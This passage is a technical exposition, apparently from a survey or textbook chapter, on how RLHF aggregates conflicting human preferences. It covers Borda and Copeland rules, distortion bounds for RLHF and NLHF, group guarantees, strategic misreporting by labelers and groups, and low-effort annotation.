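A pooled reward can also override a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that mentioning it lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 points, but an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons with one that doesn't.

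Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pattern with an identity. When all responses are equally common and people always choose what they prefer, the Borda score is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big],$$

where $u_i(y)$ is person $i$'s utility for $y$ and $F_i$ converts it into a percentile among all the responses. A response that would change someone's life and one that is merely their favorite both land at the top. This has an advantage as well, since a few people with extreme preferences can't dominate the result. But the percentile depends on which other responses are available, so people can still gain from misreporting. In the example, the 60% group could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B.

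Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order does match the order of average utilities when people's departures from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. This condition describes random labeling errors reasonably well, but it poorly describes the Pell Grant case, where nearly all of the disagreement concerns one kind of answer. They also prove that no other way of processing the data can fix this in general, because if people always choose what they prefer, even unlimited anonymous comparisons may not determine which response has the higher average utility.

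### Which comparisons the developer collects

The Borda score averages over opponents, so it depends on how often each opponent is sampled. In the 60/40 example, let $q$ be the share of C among the responses that the developer samples. A's Borda score minus B's is then $0.1 - 0.5q$, so B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. If the developer never samples C, A wins with 60% of the vote. The share of C therefore determines whether A or B comes first, even though everyone agrees that C is worse than B.

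Near-duplicates can shift this mix by accident. Suppose the developer samples five paraphrases of A, five of B and one version of C, and labelers are evenly split between paraphrases of the same answer. C's share is one in eleven, so A wins. If the model generates five paraphrases of C as well, C's share rises to a third and B wins, even though the labelers' preferences are the same. Voting theorists call these near-duplicates clones. Language models produce them all the time because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

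Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Five paraphrases then share roughly the weight one would have had, and adding a sixth barely changes the rewards. The developer still has to decide how to measure distance between responses, and that decision affects the result. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close in wording but should count as different.

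The theorem no longer applies if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, because different responses may then face different mixes of opponents. The draws aren't independent when a developer deliberately pairs similar responses, or pairs a new model's answers mainly with those of the current best model.

### Reward models with limited flexibility

The theorem also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model computes rewards from shared parameters, so raising one response's reward changes others too. The fitted rewards can then violate even unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher reward. When rewards can be set independently, the fit always meets this requirement, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score.

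Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a fitted reward can misrank responses even with just one labeler. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with the squares of the two weights adding up to 1. Response X has features $(1, 0)$, Y has $(0, 0)$ and Z has $(-0.01, 0.01)$. The labeler puts ten times as much weight on the second feature as on the first, and so ranks X over Z over Y. X is far from the other two, so the fit reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature, which separates X from them. Z then gets a slightly negative reward and falls below Y, contrary to the labeler's ranking. Y and Z are so close together that this mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

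Real training does not fix the size of the weights, but when labelers disagree, any large reward gap on a disputed pair adds to the loss, which limits the weights in much the same way. Luise Ge and coauthors first proved in 2024 that linear reward models can violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They can restore unanimity for linear rewards in an idealized setting where the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction and by equal amounts. These are existence results, so they don't show how often large reward models make such mistakes. Complete agreement among many labelers is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, because a response could then be less helpful and more toxic than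 another and still get the higher reward.

A more flexible reward model does not fully solve the problem. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle can arise even when each person has a consistent ranking, and no set of three rewards can reproduce it. All three Borda scores are equal, so the fit treats the responses as tied. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model makes finer distinctions. The other comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, and it tends to grow because finer distinctions expose more cycles. In the paper's tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, an intermediate level of detail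 often gave the smallest total error.

### Majority votes and the Copeland rule

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's answer. This changes the voting rule. Every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many other responses it beats by majority. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking by this number is the Copeland rule. In the 60/40 example, A beats both B and C, and B beats only C, so A wins and the 40% group gets its least favorite response.

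A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority. The Copeland rule always ranks it first, but the Borda count may not, as the example shows. However, the Copeland rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. A developer might take majority votes to clean up noisy labels without realizing that this can reverse the outcome.

Xiao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing the usual majority tests. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so each recorded win rate is already 0 or 1, and the fit finds the Condorcet winner if the data contain one. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. If the developer asks one randomly chosen labeler about A and B in the 60/40 example, there is a 40% chance that B will be recorded as beating A. The fit is therefore guaranteed to find the winner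 only in the recorded answers, which may not be the population's winner unless the labelers mostly agree.

### How much welfare a pooled reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a training method can serve a population that disagrees. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and define a method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\text{highest average utility any allowed policy can reach}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method learns}}.$$

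The worst case is over all possible populations. The number of comparisons is assumed to be unlimited, so the measure excludes losses from having too little data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of the highest possible average utility.

If people always chose the response they prefer, the Borda count's distortion would be infinite. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same consistency parameter $k$ for everyone. (They call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) If people value their favorite response at 1 and their least favorite at 0, and choose the favorite over the least favorite 99% of the time, $k$ is about 4.6.

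This noise is useful because it shows how much people care. The two populations above have the same rankings, so without noise A beats B 60% of the time in both. With $k = 4.6$, A beats B only 37% of the time in the population where B is the excellent compromise, because the 60% who prefer A barely do so and often choose B. In the other population, A beats B 70% of the time.

The information is still incomplete. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With $k = 4.6$, the small group chooses the special response 99% of the time and the large group rejects it just over 51% of the time. These tendencies cancel out, so every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of the others, but no method can find it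 except by guessing. The logistic curve flattens out, so people who care a hundred times as much do not win a hundred times as many extra comparisons. When each person gives only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is 2.34 at $k = 4.6$ and close to $k/2$ when $k$ is large.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and coauthors developed, achieves exactly this bound. It doesn't fit a reward at all. It sets up a game between two policies, in which each produces a response and the payoff is the chance that a random person prefers it. NLHF looks for

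$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Developers approximate it by training a model against versions of itself. If there is a Condorcet winner and no KL penalty, NLHF always produces that response. In the two-thirds cycle above, it produces each of the three responses a third of the time. Voting theorists know this rule as maximal lotteries.

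The reason NLHF does so well takes only a few lines. Its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy $\pi^{\text{best}}$ with the highest average utility. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$\sigma(k[u-v]) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; k\,(L\,u - \ell\,v),$$

where $L = \tfrac14$ is the curve's slope at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $k$. Averaging over people and responses gives $0 \le L\,U(\pi^*) - \ell\,U(\pi^{\text{best}})$, where $U$ is average utility. The distortion is therefore at most $L/\ell$, which equals the bound above. The corresponding proof for the Borda count uses the inequality twice, so its guarantee is the square of this number, or about 5.5 at $k = 4.6$.

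### Is RLHF much worse?

Without a KL penalty, RLHF produces the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at least about $k$ for large $k$ and at most of order $k^2$, which is worse than NLHF's but not disastrous.

If the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $k$. The example behind this result has three responses, A, B and C, where C is very common in the comparison data but the reference model almost never produces it. With $k = 4.6$, let 96% of people value A, B and C at about 0.22, 0 and 1, and let the other 4% value only B, at 1. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the 4% prefer it. If C appears hundreds of times as often as A or B, comparisons with C determine the rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. The tuned model can't move far enough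 to produce C, so it favors B, whose average utility is 0.04, over A, whose average utility is 0.21. In a similar example with $k = 10$, the best available policy has about 600 times the average utility of the one RLHF learns.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer restricts rewards to a fixed range. In a representative case, the distortion is of order $kB$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order $k$, the best possible up to a constant factor. In the paper's summary for a general audience,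 they describe the loss as fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

| Setting | Distortion of RLHF | Distortion of NLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No KL limit | Between about $k$ and order $k^2$ | About $k/2$ |
| KL limit, comparison data very unlike the reference model | Can grow exponentially in $k$ | About $k/2$ |
| KL limit, comparison data drawn from the reference model, clipped rewards | Order $k$ | About $k/2$ |
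| Responses in a pair not drawn independently | No bound | About $k/2$ |

The two papers are compatible, since Oko and colleagues answer a question that Gölz and colleagues had left open, about what happens when the comparison data come from the reference model. Which case better describes actual training is still disputed. In the standard pipeline, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, so the more favorable result applies. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses could have a large mismatch between the data and the reference model. Public leaderboards raise a related concern. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, while deliberately showing new and highly ranked models more often. A model's rank could then depend partly on which models it was compared with.

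NLHF's advantage also depends on assumptions. The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which is harder when two policies compete than when one maximizes a fixed reward. It also assumes that everyone is equally consistent, with the same $k$. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) drops the noise and assumes that people report complete, accurate rankings. To get finite bounds without noise, it assumes that utilities are linear in $d$ known features, with both people's preferences and responses scaled to a standard size. The best randomized rule then has a distortion of order $\sqrt{d}$, regardless of the number of responses or near-duplicates.

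The lower bound of about $k/2$ depends on how little each person reveals. If one person answered many comparisons, the developer could estimate that person's utilities directly, apart from a constant. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in the population. The developer could then maximize any social objective, including one that protects the worst-off, which is impossible when the data pools single anonymous comparisons.

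### Guarantees for each group

Low distortion guarantees only a high average, so it protects small groups no better than a weighted sum does. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups by letting the model respond differently to different people. Many chatbots already have some information about their users from account settings or saved conversations. The developer names the groups in advance, and they can overlap, so one person could count as both a student and a parent.

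A developer could run NLHF once per group if the groups didn't overlap. But someone who belongs to several groups can still receive only one policy, and treating every combination as its own group could require up to $2^K$ policies for $K$ groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, learns one policy that takes group membership as an input. On average over each group, no single fixed policy can beat it by more than a small margin, which shrinks as data accumulate. Every group therefore gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

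The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things, and the distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favorite response that the KL limit allows. The distortion for the whole population can fall below 1. If half of all users want only A and half want only B, any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that adapts to each user's preference can reach 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF.

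If group membership doesn't predict people's preferences, the old lower bound still applies. Brodkey and colleagues also avoid part of the original problem by giving different people different responses. This works for coffee, and probably for how blunt a medical answer should be, but not when the same response has to apply to everyone, as with a public chatbot's policy on requests for dangerous information.

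## How a stakeholder gains by misreporting

Stakeholders who know how a developer combines reports can often get a model they like better by submitting a false one. Under a weighted sum, they can gain by exaggerating how much they care, and under a max-min rule, by appearing worse off than they are. Under the Borda count, they can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite option lower than they really would. If a rule weights groups by size, they can gain by claiming extra members. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Crowd workers may also misreport their preferences to earn more, as *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes, but workers who lie for money need not care how the model turns out.

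### Exaggerating how much one cares

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example with two labelers and two responses. Each response has two features, say brevity and caution, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. Labeler 1 cares only about brevity, with weights $(1,0)$, and labeler 2 cares only about caution, with weights $(0,1)$. Response $a$ has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and response $b$ has $(\tfrac34,0)$. The developer picks the response with the higher total reward.

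| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1's real reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's real reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1's false report, $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both labelers report honestly, $a$ wins. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike caution by reporting the weights $(1,-1)$, $b$ wins. Labeler 1's real reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0, so their total real reward falls from 1 to 0.75.

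Labelers usually submit comparisons instead of weights, so labeler 1 has to misreport by choosing dishonestly in those comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeler 1 chooses $b$ over $a$ 56% of the time, and labeler 2 chooses $a$ over $b$ 62% of the time. To match the false weights, labeler 1 would choose $b$ 68% of the time, though anything above 62% would be enough to outweigh labeler 2's preference. On this pair, labeler 1 only has to choose $b$ more consistently than they honestly would. A developer can't easily tell this from a strong preference, for the same reason that comparisons can't show whether a decisive labeler has more at stake.

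Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length doesn't solve the problem. Labeler 1 could report $(0.6,-0.8)$, which has length 1 like the honest weights. The totals would then be 0.4 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$, so $b$ would still win.

The example ignores the KL penalty and assumes that the developer has enough data to estimate each report perfectly. With a KL penalty, the model shifts gradually from one response to another, so even a slight exaggeration helps. For a weighted sum, differentiating the exact solution $\pi^*$ gives the effect on stakeholder $i$'s real average reward of raising their reported reward for response $y$:

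$$\frac{\partial U_i(\pi^*)}{\partial \hat r_i(y)} = \frac{w_i}{\beta}\;\pi^*(y)\,\big[r_i(y) - U_i(\pi^*)\big].$$

The bracket compares response $y$ with what the model gives the stakeholder on average. Stakeholders therefore gain by overrating any response better than this average and underrating any that is worse. All else equal, this incentive is strongest for responses the model produces often, and it grows as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks. Only a stakeholder who likes every response equally has no incentive to misreport.

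Sun and colleagues fix the total or the maximum of each group's rewards, but this doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. They prove that a group can still gain by lying if it likes some responses more than others and its lowest reward is above zero. The group lowers its reported reward for its least favorite response and, if the total is fixed, adds the difference to its favorite. The model then produces the least favorite response less often, whatever the other groups report. If the group's lowest reward is already zero, whether it can gain by lying depends on how the model responds to its report, but they argue that it very likely can.

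In a simulation with five groups, ten possible responses and 100,000 random sets of preferences, one group lied while the others reported honestly. Shifting 0.01 of its reported reward from its least favorite response to its favorite raised the group's valuation of the model by about 0.009 on average. Shifting 0.05 raised it by 0.018, and shifting 0.1 raised it hardly any more.

In the medical example, everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1, and with honest reports the blunt response A beats the compromise B by 0.60 to 0.56. If group 2, the minority that prefers caution, reports that B is worth 0.7 to its members instead of the true 0.5, B's score rises to 0.64 and it wins. Group 1 can reverse this by claiming that B is worth 0 to its members instead of 0.6. The developer then ends up with the same model as if everyone had been honest, but no longer knows how much either group values the compromise.

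### One labeler against everyone else

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all of the welfare a model could have provided, compared with the moderate amount the liar took from other people in the examples above. Their result concerns a method from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that estimates each party's rewards separately and then maximizes a measure of their combined welfare, in this case the sum of the rewards. To guard against estimation errors, the method judges each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data.

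Suppose ten of eleven labelers care only about accuracy. Response $a$ is accurate and worth about 1 to each of them. Response $b$ is worth nothing to them, but it is worth 0.01 to the remaining labeler, labeler 1, because it contains a trace of something they like. It also rhymes, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are about 10 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$.

Labeler 1 could not get $b$ chosen by exaggerating their interest in the one thing they like, because $b$ contains so little of it. Even if the method let them report a weight of 10, $b$ would score only 0.1. Labeler 1 does better by claiming to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 10. Response $b$ has a lot of rhyme, so its score rises to 9.9995, just above $a$'s 9.999, and the developer picks $b$. Labeler 1 gains only 0.01, while real total welfare falls from about 10 to 0.01.

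In the general version, $B$ is the greatest length a labeler's weight vector can have and $L$ is the greatest length of a response's feature vector. Honest reports give a total welfare close to $BL$, and one liar can reduce it to any small positive number. (The proof adds up rewards, although the paper defines welfare as their average. Averaging shrinks the honest total and the total after the lie by the same factor.)

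This worst case assumes that the developer estimates every report perfectly and that some available response is full of a feature nobody cares about. It also assumes that the ten honest labelers care only a tenth as much as the method allows, so a single report at full strength can match all of them together. If they cared at full strength, they would outweigh the liar ten to one. Finally, it assumes there is no KL penalty. With one, the model would produce $a$ and $b$ in nearly the same proportions as the reference model, because the result is so close. The proof shows that adding up separately estimated rewards gives no general protection against a single liar, but it doesn't show how much damage a typical liar would do.

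A pooled reward would have chosen $a$ here. Even if labeler 1 chose $b$ in all of their own comparisons, $b$ would win only 34% of comparisons overall, because each of the others chooses $a$ 73% of the time. Pooling limits how much the intensity of one person's preference can affect the result, but people can still lie in another way.

### Ranking a rival below its real place

A pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, and voting theorists have long known that voters can manipulate the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

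In the earlier population, 60% of labelers rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A, and B wins when everyone answers honestly. If the majority instead claims to rank A over C over B, B still wins 40% of its comparisons with A, but its share of wins against C falls from 100% to 40%. The scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so the majority gets its favorite. With the same reference model and KL weight as before, the tuned model switches from nearly always producing B to producing A about 93% of the time.

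B's score falls below A's once about a third of the majority lies, which is just over a fifth of all labelers. But one labeler among thousands would hardly change the scores, so this lie generally requires a coordinated group or a very close contest.

To gain by misreporting, the majority also needs to know something about the minority's preferences. If the minority ranked C over B over A, an honest majority would get A. If the majority pushed B down in its reported ranking, C's score would rise to 0.7 and C, the majority's least favorite response, would win. A minority that expects the majority to lie can exploit this by falsely reporting that it ranks C over B over A. C then wins, which the minority prefers to A, although everyone prefers B to C.

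A lie can be tempting even without such knowledge. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, call a rule obviously manipulable if some lie improves a person's best or worst possible outcome across everything the others might report. They cite earlier research showing that the Borda count is not obviously manipulable. Labelers who know nothing about the others therefore have no obvious reason to misrank a rival under Borda, though doing so may benefit someone better informed.

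Misranking a rival works because training pushes the model toward the response with the highest reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof if the model's task is instead to choose between two given options. Their result assumes that the model faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training, that utilities are linear in known features, and that labelers always choose the option they prefer. On average, the model then affects people exactly as if a randomly drawn labeler had decided each case.

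Under these conditions, the majority in the 60/40 example would lose by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, because the model would choose C more often overall and B less often, without choosing A more often. But a chatbot writes its own answer from a vast number of possibilities, and training concentrates on those with high rewards, so the example in which lying helps seems closer to ordinary RLHF. Even in the pairwise setting, people who sometimes choose the option they like less could gain by answering more consistently than they would if they were honest.

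### Claiming to be worst off

Under a max-min rule, a labeler gains by doing almost the opposite of boasting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for MaxMin-RLHF with the same two responses as before, $a$ with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b$ with $(\tfrac34,0)$. Labeler 1 again has weights $(1,0)$, but labeler 2 now has $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Response $a$ gives each labeler a reward of 0.5, while $b$ gives 0.75 to labeler 1 and 0.375 to labeler 2. The rule picks $a$ because its lowest reward is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for $b$.

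If labeler 1 reports $(1,-1)$, response $a$ appears to give them nothing. The lowest reported reward is then 0 under $a$ and 0.375 under $b$, so the rule switches to $b$. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.125. The sum of their true rewards rises from 1 to 1.125, but the lowest true reward falls, which is what the developer was trying to prevent. If the model can mix the two responses, it produces $b$ 57% of the time and labeler 1 gets 0.64, so they still gain by misreporting.

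Labeler 1 could also understate every reward. Reporting $(0.7,0)$ makes the lowest reward 0.35 under $a$ and 0.375 under $b$, so $b$ is chosen again. Under a weighted sum, the same understatement would reduce labeler 1's influence. A developer who wants to correct for dishonest reports therefore can't assume that people always inflate their rewards.

Psomas and Verma found that max-min rules for dividing goods are especially easy to exploit. A person can claim to want only their favorite item, so that any allocation without it appears to leave them with nothing, which is the outcome a max-min rule is designed to avoid. This makes the max-min rule obviously manipulable, as is maximizing the Nash product. Maximizing the sum is not obviously manipulable when there are at least three people and everyone's values add up to the same total. These results don't carry over directly to a shared model,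 because everyone gets the same model, whereas giving one person an item takes it away from the others.

A group can still gain by lying when the Nash product is used to choose a shared model. In the medical example, the Nash product selects the compromise B. If group 1 reports that B is worth 0.5 to its members instead of 0.6, the best policy becomes a mixture of 20% A and 80% B. Group 1's real reward rises to 0.68, and group 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But too large a lie removes the gain. If group 1 claims that B is worth nothing, the model produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and group 1's real reward is back to 0.6.

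### Overstating a group's size

When the developer weights groups by size, a group can gain influence by overstating its membership, even if it reports its preferences truthfully. Suppose the medical example has 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2, and the developer maximizes the weighted sum. If group 2 claims 49 members, the compromise B overtakes the blunt response A, and if it claims 73, its favorite, C, wins. Group 2 doesn't need to know what group 1 wants, although it may want to know how large a lie is necessary.

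Sun and colleagues tested this lie, along with a more sophisticated one, using the language model Llama-2 7B. In one game, the developer tunes an assistant for a group that values harmlessness and a group that values humor. In the other, the developer tunes a model that summarizes Reddit posts for a group that values faithfulness to the original and a group that values the quality of the summary. Each group's preferences come from an existing reward model. The groups' sizes are 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3, and the developer maximizes the size-weighted sum of their rewards with a KL penalty.

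The simpler lie multiplies the group's real size by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1. It requires no information about the other group. The more sophisticated lie leaves the size alone and changes the reported reward to

$$\hat r_1 = \gamma\, r_1 + (1-\gamma)\, r_2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $r_1$ is the liar's real reward and $r_2$ is the other group's. (Sun and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) With $\gamma = 1.5$, the harmlessness group reports one and a half times its own reward minus half of the humor group's. It is pretending to dislike jokes, much as labeler 1 pretended to dislike caution. To do this, the group needs to know roughly which responses its rival likes.

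That knowledge makes the lie more effective. If the developer uses the false report as it stands, the total weight on the humor reward falls from $w_2$ to $w_2 - (\gamma-1)w_1$, so the liar cancels part of the other group's report as well as strengthening its own. The table shows the weights on harmlessness and humor under each lie.

| Real weights | Size overstated, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Rival's reward subtracted, $\gamma = 1.5$ |
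| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 : 7 | 4.5 : 7 | 4.5 : 5.5 |
| 5 : 5 | 7.5 : 5 | 7.5 : 2.5 |
| 7 : 3 | 10.5 : 3 | 10.5 : −0.5 |

In the last case the weight on humor is negative, so the developer would train the model to be less funny even though 30% of its users asked for humor.

Retraining a model for every possible lie would take a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues used a shortcut called Rewarded Soups. They trained one model on each reward separately, then averaged the models' parameters in different proportions to make hybrids. For each combination of reports, they selected the hybrid that scored highest on the developer's objective. They cite earlier research in which such hybrids performed about as well as models trained on several rewards at once.

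In both games, the lying group's valuation of the selected model rose as $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ increased. Sun and colleagues also simulated games with three groups, which value helpfulness, harmlessness and humor respectively, using scores from earlier research. The next table shows the results when group 1, the helpfulness group, lies and the others are honest. A group's valuation is its size times its average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

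| Group sizes | Group 1's lie | Group 1's valuation | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 | Triples its size | 2.66 → 3.00 | 3.08 → 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Triples its size | 1.05 → 4.00 | 6.94 → 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Subtracts rivals' rewards, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.79 → 3.00 | 5.37 → 3.00 |

After each lie, total welfare equals group 1's own valuation, so the other two groups get nothing on this scale. Total welfare falls only slightly when honest training would have favored group 1 anyway, as in the top row. It falls much more when honest training would have favored the others, and with sizes 4, 5 and 3 the lie reduces it by 42%. Groups gained less from lying when their interests overlapped. In a game where two of the groups valued different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, one of them raised its valuation from 1.03 to 1.60 by tripling its reported size, and total welfare fell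 by only a tenth.

Small lies sometimes had no effect. With group sizes of 4, 5 and 3, group 1 gained nothing by overstating its size by half, but reporting double its size raised its valuation from 1.05 to 3.54. Such jumps are expected when the developer chooses from a limited set of models, because a lie matters only if it changes which model is chosen. With full training, the outcome would probably change more smoothly, so even small lies could bring small gains.

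The groups in these experiments are reward models following a script, so the results show that a group can gain by lying, not that people would lie. Sun and colleagues also tested payments that remove the gain. Without such payments, lying is fairly easy. Anyone can overstate a group's size, and the more powerful lie requires only a fair idea of what the other group wants, which departments of the same company would often have.

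## Which incentive problems need more than one party

The lies in the previous section all gave one person's wishes more weight at other people's expense. It may seem, then, that someone who tunes a model alone has no reason to lie. The usual argument for this has three premises:

- Training produces the policy with the highest reported reward.
- The person cares only about the reward they get from that policy.
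- The training algorithm interprets the person's report correctly.

If all three hold, an honest report produces the policy with the highest real reward, so the person cannot do better by lying.

Any of these premises can fail when only one person reports. A simple way to test whether an incentive problem needs more than one party is therefore to remove everyone else and check whether the problem remains. The result affects the choice of remedy, because a voting rule that protects people from one another won't make a tired labeler read more carefully.

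### A penalty the person doesn't pay

The standard training objective subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the person reporting the reward doesn't care about that penalty, they have a reason to exaggerate, because a larger reported gap between rewards outweighs more of the penalty.

Suppose a novelist compares two responses, A and B, which the reference model produces equally often. The novelist's real rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1. The novelist can report these rewards honestly or claim that B's reward is 0.

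| | Honest report (1 and 0.5) | False report (1 and 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the tuned model produces A | 62% | 73% |
| Novelist's real average reward | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.030 | 0.111 |
| Real reward minus divergence | 0.781 | 0.755 |

The lie raises the novelist's average reward by about 0.05, even though there is nobody else to outvote. It lowers only the developer's objective, shown in the last row.

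Sun and colleagues don't give this example, but it is covered by their theorem about groups whose lowest reward is above zero. The theorem holds whatever the other groups report, so it also holds when there are no other groups. A lowest reward of zero doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the novelist's real rewards for three equally common responses are 1, 0.5 and 0, the novelist can raise their average reward from 0.660 to 0.682 by reporting 0 for the middle one.

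The developer can remove the incentive by charging the novelist for the divergence, in the same units as the reward. The novelist's payoff is then the last row of the table, the quantity that training maximizes, so honesty is optimal again. The payment rule of Sun and colleagues, a version of the VCG payment, charges each group for the loss its report causes to the rest of the objective. With one group, the rest of the objective is just the divergence penalty, so the rule reduces to the same charge.

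In practice, a lone stakeholder who finds the penalty too strong could ask for a smaller $\beta$. But they may have good reasons to want the penalty. Suppose the reward model mistakenly rates a garbled response 5 points above all the others, and the reference model produces it once in 10,000 times. The tuned model produces it about 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. The novelist's lie helps only if the fitted reward is accurate, so someone who understands this might prefer to leave the penalty alone.

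### Labelers who save effort

Most labelers work for pay, and many never use the finished model, so they may care more about their time than about the learned reward. Reading two long answers carefully takes effort, while choosing one at random takes almost none. Even a single labeler working for a single developer therefore has an incentive to choose at random.

Economists study such situations with principal–agent models, in which a principal pays an agent for work whose quality the principal can't observe directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply one to preference labeling. Each labeler treats a share $\eta$ of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful labeler would choose response A with probability $p$, the labeler actually chooses it with probability

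$$\eta\,p + \tfrac12(1-\eta).$$

With $p$ at 73% and $\eta$ at one half, A wins only 62% of the time, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.47. If labelers guess equally often on every pair, guessing pulls all Borda scores toward one half without changing their order. The developer could still recover the right ranking but would need about four times as many comparisons to measure it equally well. Guessing does more harm when labelers do it mainly on long or technical answers, because the data then contain little information about those answers.

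Developers have trouble detecting low-effort labeling because preference comparisons have no answer key. A careful labeler can legitimately disagree with an expert, and developers can learn little about any one labeler from the quality of a model trained on many people's answers. Liu and colleagues therefore propose checking whether a labeler's answers are consistent with one another. Another common method is to mix in test questions, often called golden questions, whose answers the company already knows.

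*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays a base salary plus a bonus for passing such a test. Adding test questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because labelers adjust their effort to the test. If the questions have unambiguous answers and the pass mark is 80 out of 100, a labeler who guesses on a quarter of all comparisons still passes about 99% of the time. If the company asks 1,000 questions and keeps the pass mark at 80%, luck matters less, so the labeler can guess on about a third of comparisons with the same chance of passing.

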